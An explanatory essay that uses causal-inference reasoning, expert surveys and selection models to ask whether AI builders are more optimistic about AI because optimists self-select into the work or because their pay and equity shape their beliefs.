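# Why AI builders are optimistic: self-selection or the effect of pay

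## What are the two explanations, and what would tell them apart?

People who build advanced artificial intelligence have a reputation for being more hopeful about it than other people. Surveys find no measurable difference on some questions, but where builders are more hopeful, there are two competing explanations. One is sorting, in which hopeful people enter the work, win the jobs and stay in them, so they held their beliefs before they were paid. The other is a pay effect, in which the salary, or the company shares that often come with it, changes what a person believes. Both ideas are much older than the AI industry, and each has a famous formulation that was originally about newspapers.

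The pay effect's slogan comes from Upton Sinclair, the American novelist who ran for governor of California in 1934 and lost. "It is difficult to get a man to understand something," he used to tell his audiences, "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it!" He meant the editors and publishers of the state's big papers, who would not take his plans for old-age pensions seriously. Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* traces the line to the *Oakland Tribune* of 11 December 1934, which was serialising Sinclair's campaign memoir, *I, Candidate for Governor: And How I Got Licked*. WIST (2020), a collection of quotations, places it in chapter 20 of the book. Many people credit the journalist H. L. Mencken, but Quote Investigator found no support for that.

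The idea predates Sinclair's wording. Quote Investigator also reprints a 1922 passage by the English author C. E. M. Joad about a parson who cannot admit an agnostic's arguments because his salary depends on not letting the agnostic refute him. The parson is a poor example because most parsons presumably believed in God before anyone offered them a parish, and would not concede the point even without the salary.

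That is sorting, and its best-known statement came from Noam Chomsky, the linguist and political critic, in a BBC2 interview with the British journalist Andrew Marr in February 1996. Chomsky argued that the mainstream press keeps opinion within narrow limits. Marr took this to mean that journalists like him censor themselves, and asked how Chomsky could know that. Chomsky replied that he wasn't saying they did. "I'm sure you believe everything you're saying," he told Marr, but "if you believe something different, you wouldn't be sitting where you're sitting." *Uncovering the ignorance of the BBC’s big beasts*, by the journalist Ian Sinclair, quotes the reply this way. Another transcript, *Chomsky. Transcript. TheBigIdea. AndrewMarr. BBC2. 14feb1996* (2014), has "believed" for "believe".

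Chomsky also described a mechanism, an imperfect filtering system that starts in kindergarten and favours the obedient. In his account, the system filters people out rather than paying them to change their minds. For example, a referee may remark that a graduate school applicant doesn't get along too well with his colleagues, and whoever reads the application understands this as a warning.

The two remarks imply different things about what happens when someone no longer needs their salary, though writers often treat them as one. Ian Sinclair, for example, argues that Marr rose in his profession because of the outlook he already had, then closes his article with Upton Sinclair's line about the salary as if it summed up the matter. Suppose Marr had inherited a fortune in 1996 and no longer needed wages. His opinions would have stayed the same if Chomsky was right about him, but if Upton Sinclair's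 remark applied, he would have found it easier to understand things his salary had depended on his not understanding.

### Who is a builder, and optimistic about what?

Here, a builder is a person who founds an AI company or does technical work at one to make AI systems more capable. This excludes safety researchers, lawyers and salespeople, although many of them have the same financial interest. That interest is why people quote Upton Sinclair against AI companies in particular. Besides a salary, staff receive equity, an ownership stake that vests (becomes theirs to keep) once they have worked there long enough. According to *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, an online essay, nearly all AI company staff get a substantial part of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if their employer stopped building and releasing models. Builders therefore have a financial motive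 not to conclude that the next model is too dangerous to build, but this doesn't yet show that the motive has affected anyone's beliefs.

"Optimistic" needs splitting too, because it covers at least three separate beliefs:

- Optimism about progress is the expectation that AI will become powerful soon.
- Optimism about safety is the expectation that powerful AI will turn out well, or at least that people will be able to control it.
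- Comparative optimism is the belief that the outcome is better if one's own company builds the technology than if others do.

A person can hold one of these without the rest, and expecting fast progress may be what makes someone afraid. In a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote that his colleagues in the field "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Anyone who believes that is very optimistic about progress but not about safety. Coxon is only one person describing his colleagues, and he had been at Anthropic for just four months, after working at OpenAI, so his account doesn't show how many of them think this way.

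The reverse combination also exists. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he didn't think anything his company or others would work on over the next year came near the more existential risks. He was reassuring about safety, at least for that year, because he expected modest progress.

Comparative optimism requires very little optimism about safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a civilizational catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 percent, and his company builds it anyway. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of a book that argues against building superhuman AI at all, criticizes him for this. The page argues that if a company thinks it must charge ahead because others already are, it should be begging world leaders to stop the race. That is an objection to how the company acts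 on its belief, but the belief itself is coherent, since someone can think the odds are bad for everyone and still think they are a bit less bad if his own firm leads.

Pay can also lead people to build AI without making them optimistic about it. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* considers the cynic's explanation of why people work on a technology that may kill them: they assume that someone else will build it if they don't, and they might as well get rich first. The same page grants this explanation "a grain of truth". A builder who reasons this way thinks the outcome is equally bad whoever gets there first. Money has changed what he does but not what he believes, so he is not an example of the pay effect.

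### Splitting the gap

The optimism gap is the difference in average belief between builders and some comparison group, such as AI researchers at universities. Standard reasoning from economics can help divide it between sorting and pay. *The Experimental Ideal*, a draft textbook chapter by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, introduces this reasoning with an example about hospitals. In a 2005 American health survey, people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and those who hadn't averaged 2.07. The obvious explanation is that people who go to hospital were in worse health to begin with, though the averages alone would also fit hospitals making people ill. Measuring the hospital's effect would require comparing the patients' health with what it would have been had they stayed at home, which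 nobody can observe.

Now put pay in the place of the hospital. For each person, imagine two beliefs: $B^1$, what the person believes while receiving an AI company's pay, and $B^0$, what the same person would believe without it. For builders, only $B^1$ is ever visible. For everyone else, only $B^0$ is. Writing $E$ for an average,

$$\underbrace{E[B^1 \mid \text{builder}] - E[B^0 \mid \text{other}]}_{\text{optimism gap}} = \underbrace{E[B^1 \mid \text{builder}] - E[B^0 \mid \text{builder}]}_{\text{pay effect}} + \underbrace{E[B^0 \mid \text{builder}] - E[B^0 \mid \text{other}]}_{\text{sorting}}$$

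The pay effect is the builders' average belief with pay, minus what the same people would believe on average without it. Sorting is that counterfactual belief minus the average belief of the comparison group. Angrist and Pischke call the first term the "average treatment effect on the treated" and the second "selection bias". The two terms always add up to the difference in average belief between the builders and the comparison group, because the counterfactual belief is subtracted in one and added in the other.

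In a hypothetical survey, people rate how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that advanced AI will turn out well. Builders average 70 and the comparison group averages 50, a gap of 20 points. If we somehow knew that the same builders would have averaged 62 without pay, we could attribute 8 points of the gap to pay (70 − 62) and the other 12 to self-selection (62 − 50).

The trouble is the 62. A survey taken at one moment returns the 70 and the 50, and those two figures fit any division whatever:

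| Builders' average if unpaid (invented) | Pay effect | Sorting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | +25 | −5 | 20 |
| 50 | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| 62 | +8 | +12 | 20 |
| 70 | 0 | +20 | 20 |
| 75 | −5 | +25 | 20 |

In the top row, builders are naturally pessimistic and pay has made them optimistic, while in the bottom row they are naturally enthusiastic and the job has made them slightly less so. A larger sample would make the 70 and the 50 more precise, but it wouldn't help us tell which row is right.

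For the same reason, the absence of a gap doesn't rule out a pay effect. Suppose a company attracts people who worry about AI and who would average 42 if nobody paid them. If pay lifts their average by 8 points, they reach 50, the same as everyone else, and the survey shows no gap. Angrist and Pischke give the equivalent warning about hospitals, where selection bias can completely hide a real benefit.

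Asking builders in the survey whether the money has influenced them probably wouldn't do much to tell the two explanations apart. Builders who were already hopeful when they started will correctly say no. Builders whose hope came from the money will also say no if their belief is motivated, meaning that they hold it sincerely but it is shaped partly by what they would like to be true. Marr and Chomsky never disputed Marr's sincerity, but that didn't settle their disagreement.

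Self-selection is also a problem for a more promising comparison, between builders who own a lot of equity and builders who own little, because people who already believe in the company have more reason to take shares instead of cash. *Potential Outcomes and Causal Inference*, a set of lecture slides, shows how badly this kind of choice can distort a comparison. In its example, two of four imaginary workers sign up for job training, which is worth $10,000 a year to each of the four. Without training, the two who sign up would have averaged $35,000 and the other two $15,000. With it, the trained pair averages $30,000 more than the untrained pair, three times the true effect.

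### Other things that could produce a gap

There are at least four possible explanations besides the two represented on the right-hand side of the equation.

Builders may have better information, because they use systems that the public hasn't seen. A commenter on the online post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* assumes that many employees of Waymo, the self-driving car company, think the technology is further along than the public realizes, because they have inside knowledge. To the extent that better information explains the gap, it is a reason to listen to builders. It seems a better reason to trust their views on progress than on safety, since seeing this year's unreleased model is less helpful for judging whether people could control a far stronger one.

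Colleagues also influence what people expect from AI. Someone who works every day with people who expect it to go well may come to expect the same, even without owning equity.

Attrition is another form of sorting. When people who disagree leave, the average belief of those who remain shifts, which can look just like persuasion from outside. If five employees put the chance of a good outcome at 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 percent, and the one who said 40 quits, the company's average rises from 60 to 65 percent even though nobody has changed their mind.

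Finally, surveys and interviews record what people say, which may not be what they think. Chomsky told Marr that he knew some of the best investigative reporters in America, and that they privately regarded the media as a sham and tried to play it like a violin. Readers couldn't have told this from their bylines. An AI builder might keep quiet about his fears to protect the share price, or exaggerate them because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Coxon evidently expected to be suspected of exaggerating. He wrote that the fear was no "marketing stunt", and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by talking up Anthropic's valuation.

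The equation counts the influence of information and colleagues under either sorting or pay, depending on what "without pay" means, though it doesn't really belong under either. If "without pay" means that a builder does the same job for nothing, she still sees the unreleased models and has lunch with the same people, so whatever she picks up from them counts under sorting. If it means that she never took the job, that influence counts under pay. Here, the pay effect means only the effect of the money with the job held fixed, so the 12 points for sorting in the invented example assume that information and colleagues contributed nothing. If they had contributed 5 points, sorting itself would account for only 7.

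The equation doesn't show whether 70 or 50 is closer to the truth. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* discusses the opposite case, executives who warn about AI and may profit from warning. It argues that their incentives affect how far we should trust them but have no bearing on whether the danger is real. Likewise, an optimistic belief that somebody holds because of his salary can still be correct.

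### Four comparisons that can separate them

To improve on a one-time survey, a researcher needs some evidence of what builders would believe without the pay, which four comparisons provide.

1. **The same people before and after joining.** Optimism that was already there before the first payslip cannot be the work of the pay, while a rise after joining, beyond any rise among similar people who stayed out, points to something about the job.
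2. **Random assignment of a stake.** If a lottery decides who receives a financial interest, the winners and losers held the same beliefs on average beforehand, and a later difference between them must come from the stake.
3. **Separate randomization of the pay advertised and the pay received.** If chance decides which pay each applicant sees advertised, and a second draw decides what each recruit actually gets, then recruits who saw different offers but receive the same pay reveal sorting, and recruits who saw the same offer but receive different pay reveal the pay effect.
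4. **Beliefs after the stake ends.** Optimism that the money was propping up should fade once the person no longer has the stake, and optimism that the person brought along should stay.

Following people into the job is probably the easiest of these to carry out at an AI company and the worst at isolating the effect of pay, since new hires get inside information and new colleagues along with the salary. It can also miss the effect entirely, because pay may keep a belief from changing, as it does for the man in Upton Sinclair's remark, whose salary keeps him from understanding something. Suppose a builder joins at 70, and the evidence over the next three years would have brought her down to 60 if she had owned no shares. If she stays at 70 because she owns them, her before and after answers are identical, even though the pay effect is 10 points. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a chapter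 of Scott Cunningham's textbook on causal inference, gives the example of a sailor who turns her rudder to cancel out the wind exactly. The boat goes straight, and an onlooker wrongly concludes that the rudder is broken. A before-and-after study can detect the pay effect only if it also tracks people who see the same evidence but have no financial stake in it.

A lottery avoids this, because winners and losers face the same outside conditions. But it is less realistic. No AI company is likely to hand out founders' shares by lot, so experimenters have to use smaller stakes and usually study beliefs about something other than AI. Studying people after their stake ends involves real money and real careers, but people mostly choose when to resign and when to sell, and a builder who has started to have doubts has a reason to do both. If her optimism drops afterward, the doubts may have come first.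 The comparison is much more convincing when something other than her own opinion determines when her stake ends.

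## Are AI builders more optimistic than other experts?

Whether AI builders are more optimistic than other experts depends on the kind of optimism. In a large panel survey of forecasts about AI progress, people from the AI industry answered much like other experts, although the heads of the leading companies, and probably their researchers too, expect considerably faster progress. Company experts are a little more hopeful than university experts about what AI will do to society. The one large gap is in trust in the companies themselves.

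### Progress

The forecasts come from LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. Its four groups of experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. They predict outcomes that can later be checked, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030. The institute compared each group's forecasts with those of every other group, using questions from the first three rounds on which one direction clearly meant more progress. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8 percent).

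The institute considers this similar to what chance would produce. At the 5 percent threshold it used, about 20 of the 408 comparisons would have come out significant even if all four groups held the same views. That reading is slightly generous, because if the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more significant results only about once in a hundred times. But they aren't independent, because the same people answered many questions, so a group that happened to recruit a few enthusiasts would differ from the others on many of them. Only three of the six possible pairings of groups involve the industry, so about half of the 408 comparisons don't include builders.

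A bigger problem is who the industry people were. Only 20 of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Suppose those 20 put the chance of some breakthrough 20 points higher than everyone else does, while the other 56 agree with the economists. The industry average then rises by only $20 \times \tfrac{20}{76} \approx 5$ points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison of 76 industry people with 68 economists can't reliably tell a gap smaller than about 8 points from chance, so it would probably miss this one. Comparing just the 20 with the economists would probably catch it, since the margin there is about 12 points and the gap is 20. (Apart from the group sizes, I have invented these numbers.)

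LEAP's result makes it unlikely that the AI industry as a whole expects much faster progress than other experts do. It does not rule out a substantial gap between other experts and people at the few companies usually meant by "AI builders".

The heads of those companies publicly predict faster change than LEAP's experts do. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. In May he said that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2 percent by 2030. The institute also described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. On average, its experts predicted that 23 percent of their fellow panelists would eventually pick this scenario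 as the closest match to reality. This contrast is hard to interpret because chief executives also have to raise money, and their public predictions may be bolder than what they believe.

Interviews with AI companies' staff are more informative. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The frontier staff mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements to AI that can do AI research. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. They were also more sceptical of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a better one until the process no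 longer needs people.

The divide had exceptions. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes the field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea beforehand, but a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

Comparing seven people with nine is not enough to measure a gap, and the researchers didn't choose the interviewees at random. They invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal recommendations or contacts from a training programme for AI safety research. Still, the interviews are consistent with LEAP's result. All seven company interviewees came from frontier companies, which supplied only a minority of LEAP's industry group.

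### Safety and trust

The best data on the other kinds of optimism are older. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024, and 5,410 members of the public. It compiled a list of people who had published or spoken at any of 21 AI conferences, and 12 percent of them completed the survey. About two thirds of these experts worked at a college or university and 21 percent at a private company.

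| | University experts | Company experts | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the US positively over 20 years | 55% | 63% | 17% |
| Expect it to affect the US negatively | 17% | 10% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% | 11% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | 62% |

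Company experts are 8 percentage points more likely than university experts to be positive about AI's overall effect. The survey had roughly 670 university respondents and 210 company respondents, so chance could move that difference by 7 or 8 points either way even in a random sample, and this sample wasn't random. Pew Research Center describes the two groups' views of the government as similar, though they also differ by 8 points.

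Both groups differ much more from the public than from each other. University experts, most of whom own no shares in an AI company, are 38 points more likely than the public to expect a positive effect. Attributing the whole difference between builders and the public to equity overlooks this gap.

The experts' views differed more by gender than by employer, with 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expecting a positive effect. If the company group contained 10 percentage points more men than the university group, that alone would produce nearly 3 points of the 8-point gap between the groups.

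Trust in companies shows a different pattern. The gap between company and university experts is 21 points, far too large to blame on sampling error, and the university experts answer almost exactly as the public does. Knowing a lot about AI evidently isn't enough to make people trust the companies. Some of the gap may exist because company experts are more trusting in general, since they were also 8 points less doubtful about the government. Subtracting that difference would still leave 13 points specific to companies.

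Unsurprisingly, experts who work for companies think better of companies, and the same is probably true of other professions. Either self-selection or pay could explain this. Still, nearly four in ten company experts had little or no confidence in companies, and one interviewed by Pew didn't think responsibility weighed very heavily when companies decide what to pursue and how quickly to release it.

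This question comes closest to measuring comparative optimism, but it is about US companies in general. An engineer who thinks her employer is careful and its rivals are reckless could honestly answer either way.

As with LEAP, many of the company experts probably weren't builders. The list of conferences included the AI in Finance Summit and the NLP Summit Healthcare. Speakers there may well work for banks and hospital suppliers that use AI, so their pay wouldn't depend on whether OpenAI releases its next model.

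*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey that covered danger more directly. Its 111 respondents, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements appear below. In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

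| Average agreement, 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Industry respondents were somewhat more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but somewhat less inclined to think we can always turn the machines off. The two groups differed by less than half a point on all nine statements. This is weak evidence that they agree, because Field's percentages imply only about 14 industry respondents. With so few, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.7 points or hide one.

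In the interviews, AI builders were, if anything, more worried than academics. Of the 25 researchers, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues note that the participants who showed little concern about it were largely academics. They also tended to doubt that progress would be fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion, so they had less reason to worry about one.

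### The comparison groups are sorted too

All of these gaps depend on the comparison group as much as on the builders, and safety researchers are the clearest case. Most of those in Field's survey came from a single Cambridge fellowship for people working on AI safety, and people who think the risks are overstated have little reason to apply for it. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the industry average is 2 points above the safety researchers' average. The academic average is also 1.7 points above the safety researchers', so most of the gap reflects how unusual the safety researchers are. They were also the most likely to believe that existing methods can produce AGI, which may be part of why they chose the field.

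Even if safety researchers were less unusual, comparing them with builders would be a poor way to look for an effect of pay, because many safety researchers own the same kind of equity. If owning it raised each person's optimism by 10 points, the difference between a builder and a safety researcher who both own it would stay the same.

AI companies recruit from universities, which complicates the seemingly more natural comparison with university researchers. Lab staff told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. Their departure also lowers average optimism at the universities. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, all at universities, and half rate the prospects for AI at 60 and half at 40, for an average of 50. If 25 of the more hopeful ones move to companies, the company average is 60 and the university average drops to about 47. The gap is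 now 13 points, although those who moved were only 10 points above the original average and nobody has changed their mind.

Academics have their own incentives. A professor in the interviews described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks ridicule as a crackpot, and a researcher at a frontier company thought that academics who discuss such things fear for their funding. If so, university researchers' views don't show what builders would believe without a stake, because the researchers have different stakes. Some of Pew's university respondents may also have been hoping for a job in industry, since 40 percent of all the experts were students.

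Four of the interviewees had already left frontier companies, and they had mixed views on how clear the path is. One would expect this if some people leave because they have stopped believing and others leave for unrelated reasons, but four people are too few to show how common either is.

LEAP also surveys about 60 superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments about world politics, not for their interest in AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, 69.8 percent of them expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of the AI experts. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few superforecasters, and the experts' figure combines company staff with other experts. Still, the result suggests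 that people can be optimistic about AI without working in it.

### Do builders know something that others don't?

If frontier staff expect faster progress, they may be better informed. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that the main difference was first-hand experience. People inside the labs remember what the systems could do two and four years ago, and they remember the arguments for an imminent slowdown that turned out to be wrong.

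The panel's record gives some support for this, because its experts have been too cautious. In late 2025 LEAP asked how well the best AI system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. This is less dramatic than it sounds, since a commenter on the post calculated that it meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3 of the 15. But the institute had found the same bias on three older tests, and it appeared again in 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that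 take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before that survey had closed.

If a gap comes from information, it should shrink as the information spreads. Something like this has happened between LEAP's experts and its superforecasters, who have no special knowledge of AI. The institute asked both groups how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10. In the summer of 2025 the experts averaged 7.86 and the superforecasters 7.50. By the following spring the superforecasters had risen to 7.89, almost exactly the experts' earlier average, while the experts had risen to 8.06. This suggests that the experts had known something the superforecasters hadn't, or at least had noticed it sooner.

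These results don't show that builders forecast better than other experts. LEAP's median covers all of its experts, and since the industry group's forecasts looked like everyone else's, its members were probably too cautious as well. The panel's caution also doesn't mean the chief executives are right. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert still expected AGI only in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, and these experts tend to underestimate progress, but the truth could be far from both forecasts.

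Being right about progress is also poor evidence of being right about safety. LEAP's experts expect faster progress to bring more danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. They also expect larger benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 of 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. On these forecasts, a builder who correctly foresaw rapid progress would have reason to expect both more good and more harm, and we couldn't judge from his forecasting record whether he has weighed them correctly.

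AI builders also get much less practice at judging safety than at judging capabilities. They can find out within weeks that they were wrong about a programming test, and learn from the mistake. But a forecast that people will be able to control systems far more capable than today's can't be proved wrong until such systems exist, and by then the mistake might do serious harm.

The arguments people make about safety don't seem to depend on inside knowledge either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast had said about the risks of AI. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones to find where the reasoning diverged. On whether AI could wipe out humanity, the two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun,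 an AI researcher who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, agree about the present state of the technology but differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

Access to an unreleased model mostly provides current facts, so it wouldn't settle a disagreement like that. This counts only modestly against the information explanation, because Koçak and colleagues could analyse only what guests said in public, and a guest who had seen something alarming or reassuring at work might not have been free to mention it.

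## How can sorting alone make builders too optimistic?

When the known facts don't settle whether advanced AI will turn out well, sensible people will estimate its chances very differently, and the people who go on to build it will mostly be those with high estimates. So as a group, builders may be too optimistic even before they have earned anything from AI.

Sorting alone can make builders too optimistic in two ways. First, some people are hopeful by temperament in every decision they make, and this draws them to risky ventures. Second, even without any bias, some people will overestimate a venture's prospects and others will underestimate them, and those who overestimate are the ones who act.

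Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea that temperament affects which markets people enter. In a 1999 experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, participants decided whether to enter a market. According to *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022), those who overrated themselves relative to others were more likely to choose markets that rewarded relative performance. This kind of overconfidence is only part of what we mean by optimism here. An engineer may be far too sure that her team will beat its rivals and still have no particular view on whether people can control what the team builds.

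A hopeful temperament, unlike an honest error about one venture, should also affect a builder's other judgments, such as how long she expects to live and what she thinks of ventures she turned down. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2021) deals with the same problem in decision-making generally. The options that people rank highest tend to turn out worse than they estimated. Part of the shortfall may come from general optimism and part simply from having picked the option with the highest estimate, and Vilkkumaa and Liesiö try to work out how much each contributes.

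### Honest errors in one direction

Suppose that the chance of advanced AI turning out well is really 40 percent. Nobody knows this, but a large number of engineers study the question and each forms an estimate. The estimates follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 40 with a standard deviation of 20 points, so about two thirds of them lie between 20 and 60. Everyone whose estimate is above 60 percent goes to work for an AI company. About 16 percent of the engineers do, and their average estimate is

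$$40 + 20 \times \frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} = 40 + 20 \times \frac{0.2420}{0.1587} \approx 70.5$$

Here $\varphi(1)$ is the height of the standard normal curve one standard deviation above the mean, where the bar of 60 lies, and $1-\Phi(1)$ is the share of people above the bar.

These builders are about 30 points too optimistic, although the engineers as a whole are right on average. The engineers who stay out average about 34, because those with the highest estimates became builders. A survey comparing the two groups would show a gap of 36 points, all of it caused by sorting.

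How large the error is depends on how high people set the bar:

| Estimate needed to join | Share who join | Joiners' average | Points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 45.8% | 5.8 |
| 40% | 50% | 56.0% | 16.0 |
| 60% | 16% | 70.5% | 30.5 |
| 80% | 2% | 87.5% | 47.5 |

(These figures are slightly off because a normal curve puts a few estimates below 0 or above 100.) If nearly everyone joins, the joiners' estimates are nearly right on average, but a job that only enthusiasts would take attracts the people who overestimated the most.

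The error is also larger when the question is harder. If the engineers' estimates had a standard deviation of only 10 points, those above 60 would average 64 instead of 70.5, and there would be far fewer of them. In The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017), Feiler discusses a paper he wrote with Jordan Tong and Anastasia Ivantsova, in which they argue that the harder it is to tell what each option is worth, the more people tend to overrate the one they pick. Few questions are as uncertain as how AI will turn out, so this form of sorting should have an unusually strong effect there.

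The engineers in the example had one venture to accept or refuse. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), economist Eric Van den Steen models people who choose among several actions and pick the one they think most likely to succeed. He argues that they are then more likely to choose an action whose chances they overestimated than one whose chances they underestimated. Suppose a founder is considering ten plans for making AI safe, each with a true 40 percent chance of working, and her errors are independent with the same 20-point standard deviation. On average, she will give the plan that looks best to her a 71 percent chance. With three plans, she would give it 57 percent.

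This model can also produce comparative optimism. Suppose one founder gives plan A a 70 percent chance of success and plan B 40 percent, while a second founder gives plan A 40 percent and plan B 70 percent. If each adopts the plan she favours, each will believe that her own company has the better plan and that her rival is overestimating her chances by 30 points. This can happen even if neither founder is vain or influenced by her equity.

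### One optimist is enough

A company needs many employees but only a few founders, and the people who found companies may be much further from the average than the people who join them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any member of a group can go ahead alone. Each of $N$ people wants only the common good and launches a project if they estimate its value to be above zero. The true value, $V^*$, is negative, so nobody should launch it. Each person's estimate is $V^*$ plus an independent random error that is as likely to be negative as positive.

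Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an error is smaller than $x$. A person correctly stays out if his error is too small to lift his estimate above zero, which has probability $F(-V^*)$. All $N$ of them stay out with probability $F(-V^*)^N$, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a lone decision-maker launches the bad project about 16 percent of the time. The probability that at least one person launches it is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. In one of the paper's historical examples, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a grazier who reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, did so in 1859, and they destroyed large areas of farmland.

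Bostrom and his co-authors got the idea from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that the other participants in an auction may include everyone in the world who is interested in the item. Most of them never bid. People who considered founding an AI company and decided against it are equally hard to count, but they all belong in $N$. If 100 engineers from the worked example had each been able to found a company, the most hopeful one would on average have put the chance of a good outcome at about 90 percent.

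The model probably exaggerates this effect for AI, because it assumes that people's errors are independent. AI researchers read the same papers and know each other, so they share many of their errors. A hundred people who make much the same mistake behave more like five or ten independent ones. Shared errors can still make the whole group too hopeful or too gloomy, but they leave a smaller gap between the people who go ahead and the people who don't.

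### Why people don't correct the error

A perfectly rational person would anticipate this. Suppose everyone knows that the chances of success for ventures of this kind average 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Statisticians call this shared starting belief a common prior. Since the prior is as uncertain as a person's own estimate, she should give the two equal weight. An engineer whose own estimate is 70 percent should revise it to $(70+40)/2 = 55$ percent and stay out. She would need an estimate above 80 percent to clear the bar of 60.

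She should also take account of other people's decisions. Say her estimate was 84, which she has corrected to 62, and she then learns that four equally well-informed engineers averaged 35. Giving the prior and all five estimates the same weight produces

$$\frac{40 + 84 + 4 \times 35}{6} = 44$$

and she stays out after all. If she can't find out what the others thought, she can still reason that she is probably the most hopeful of the five, or they would have joined too. Careful bidders do this at auctions by offering less than they think the item is worth. In one example that Bostrom and colleagues calculate, two people who can each act alone should wait for an estimate about half a standard deviation above zero, and four people should wait for a full one.

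These corrections make joiners right on average over many ventures, but joiners can still be wrong about a single venture such as AI. If the true chance for AI is 40 percent, the engineers who still clear the bar after allowing for the prior will overestimate it by about 24 percentage points. But only about 2 percent of the engineers will make that mistake, compared with 16 percent without the corrections.

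The error therefore lasts only if people fail to make these corrections, and they might fail for two reasons. The first is that they start from different priors, as in Van den Steen's model. An engineer may think that new technologies nearly always turn out well, and see no reason to start from 40. When her colleagues decline to join, she doesn't take this as evidence that she is wrong, because she already knew that they started from a gloomier view, which she thinks is mistaken. She and her colleagues may never agree, even if they all reason correctly from their own priors.

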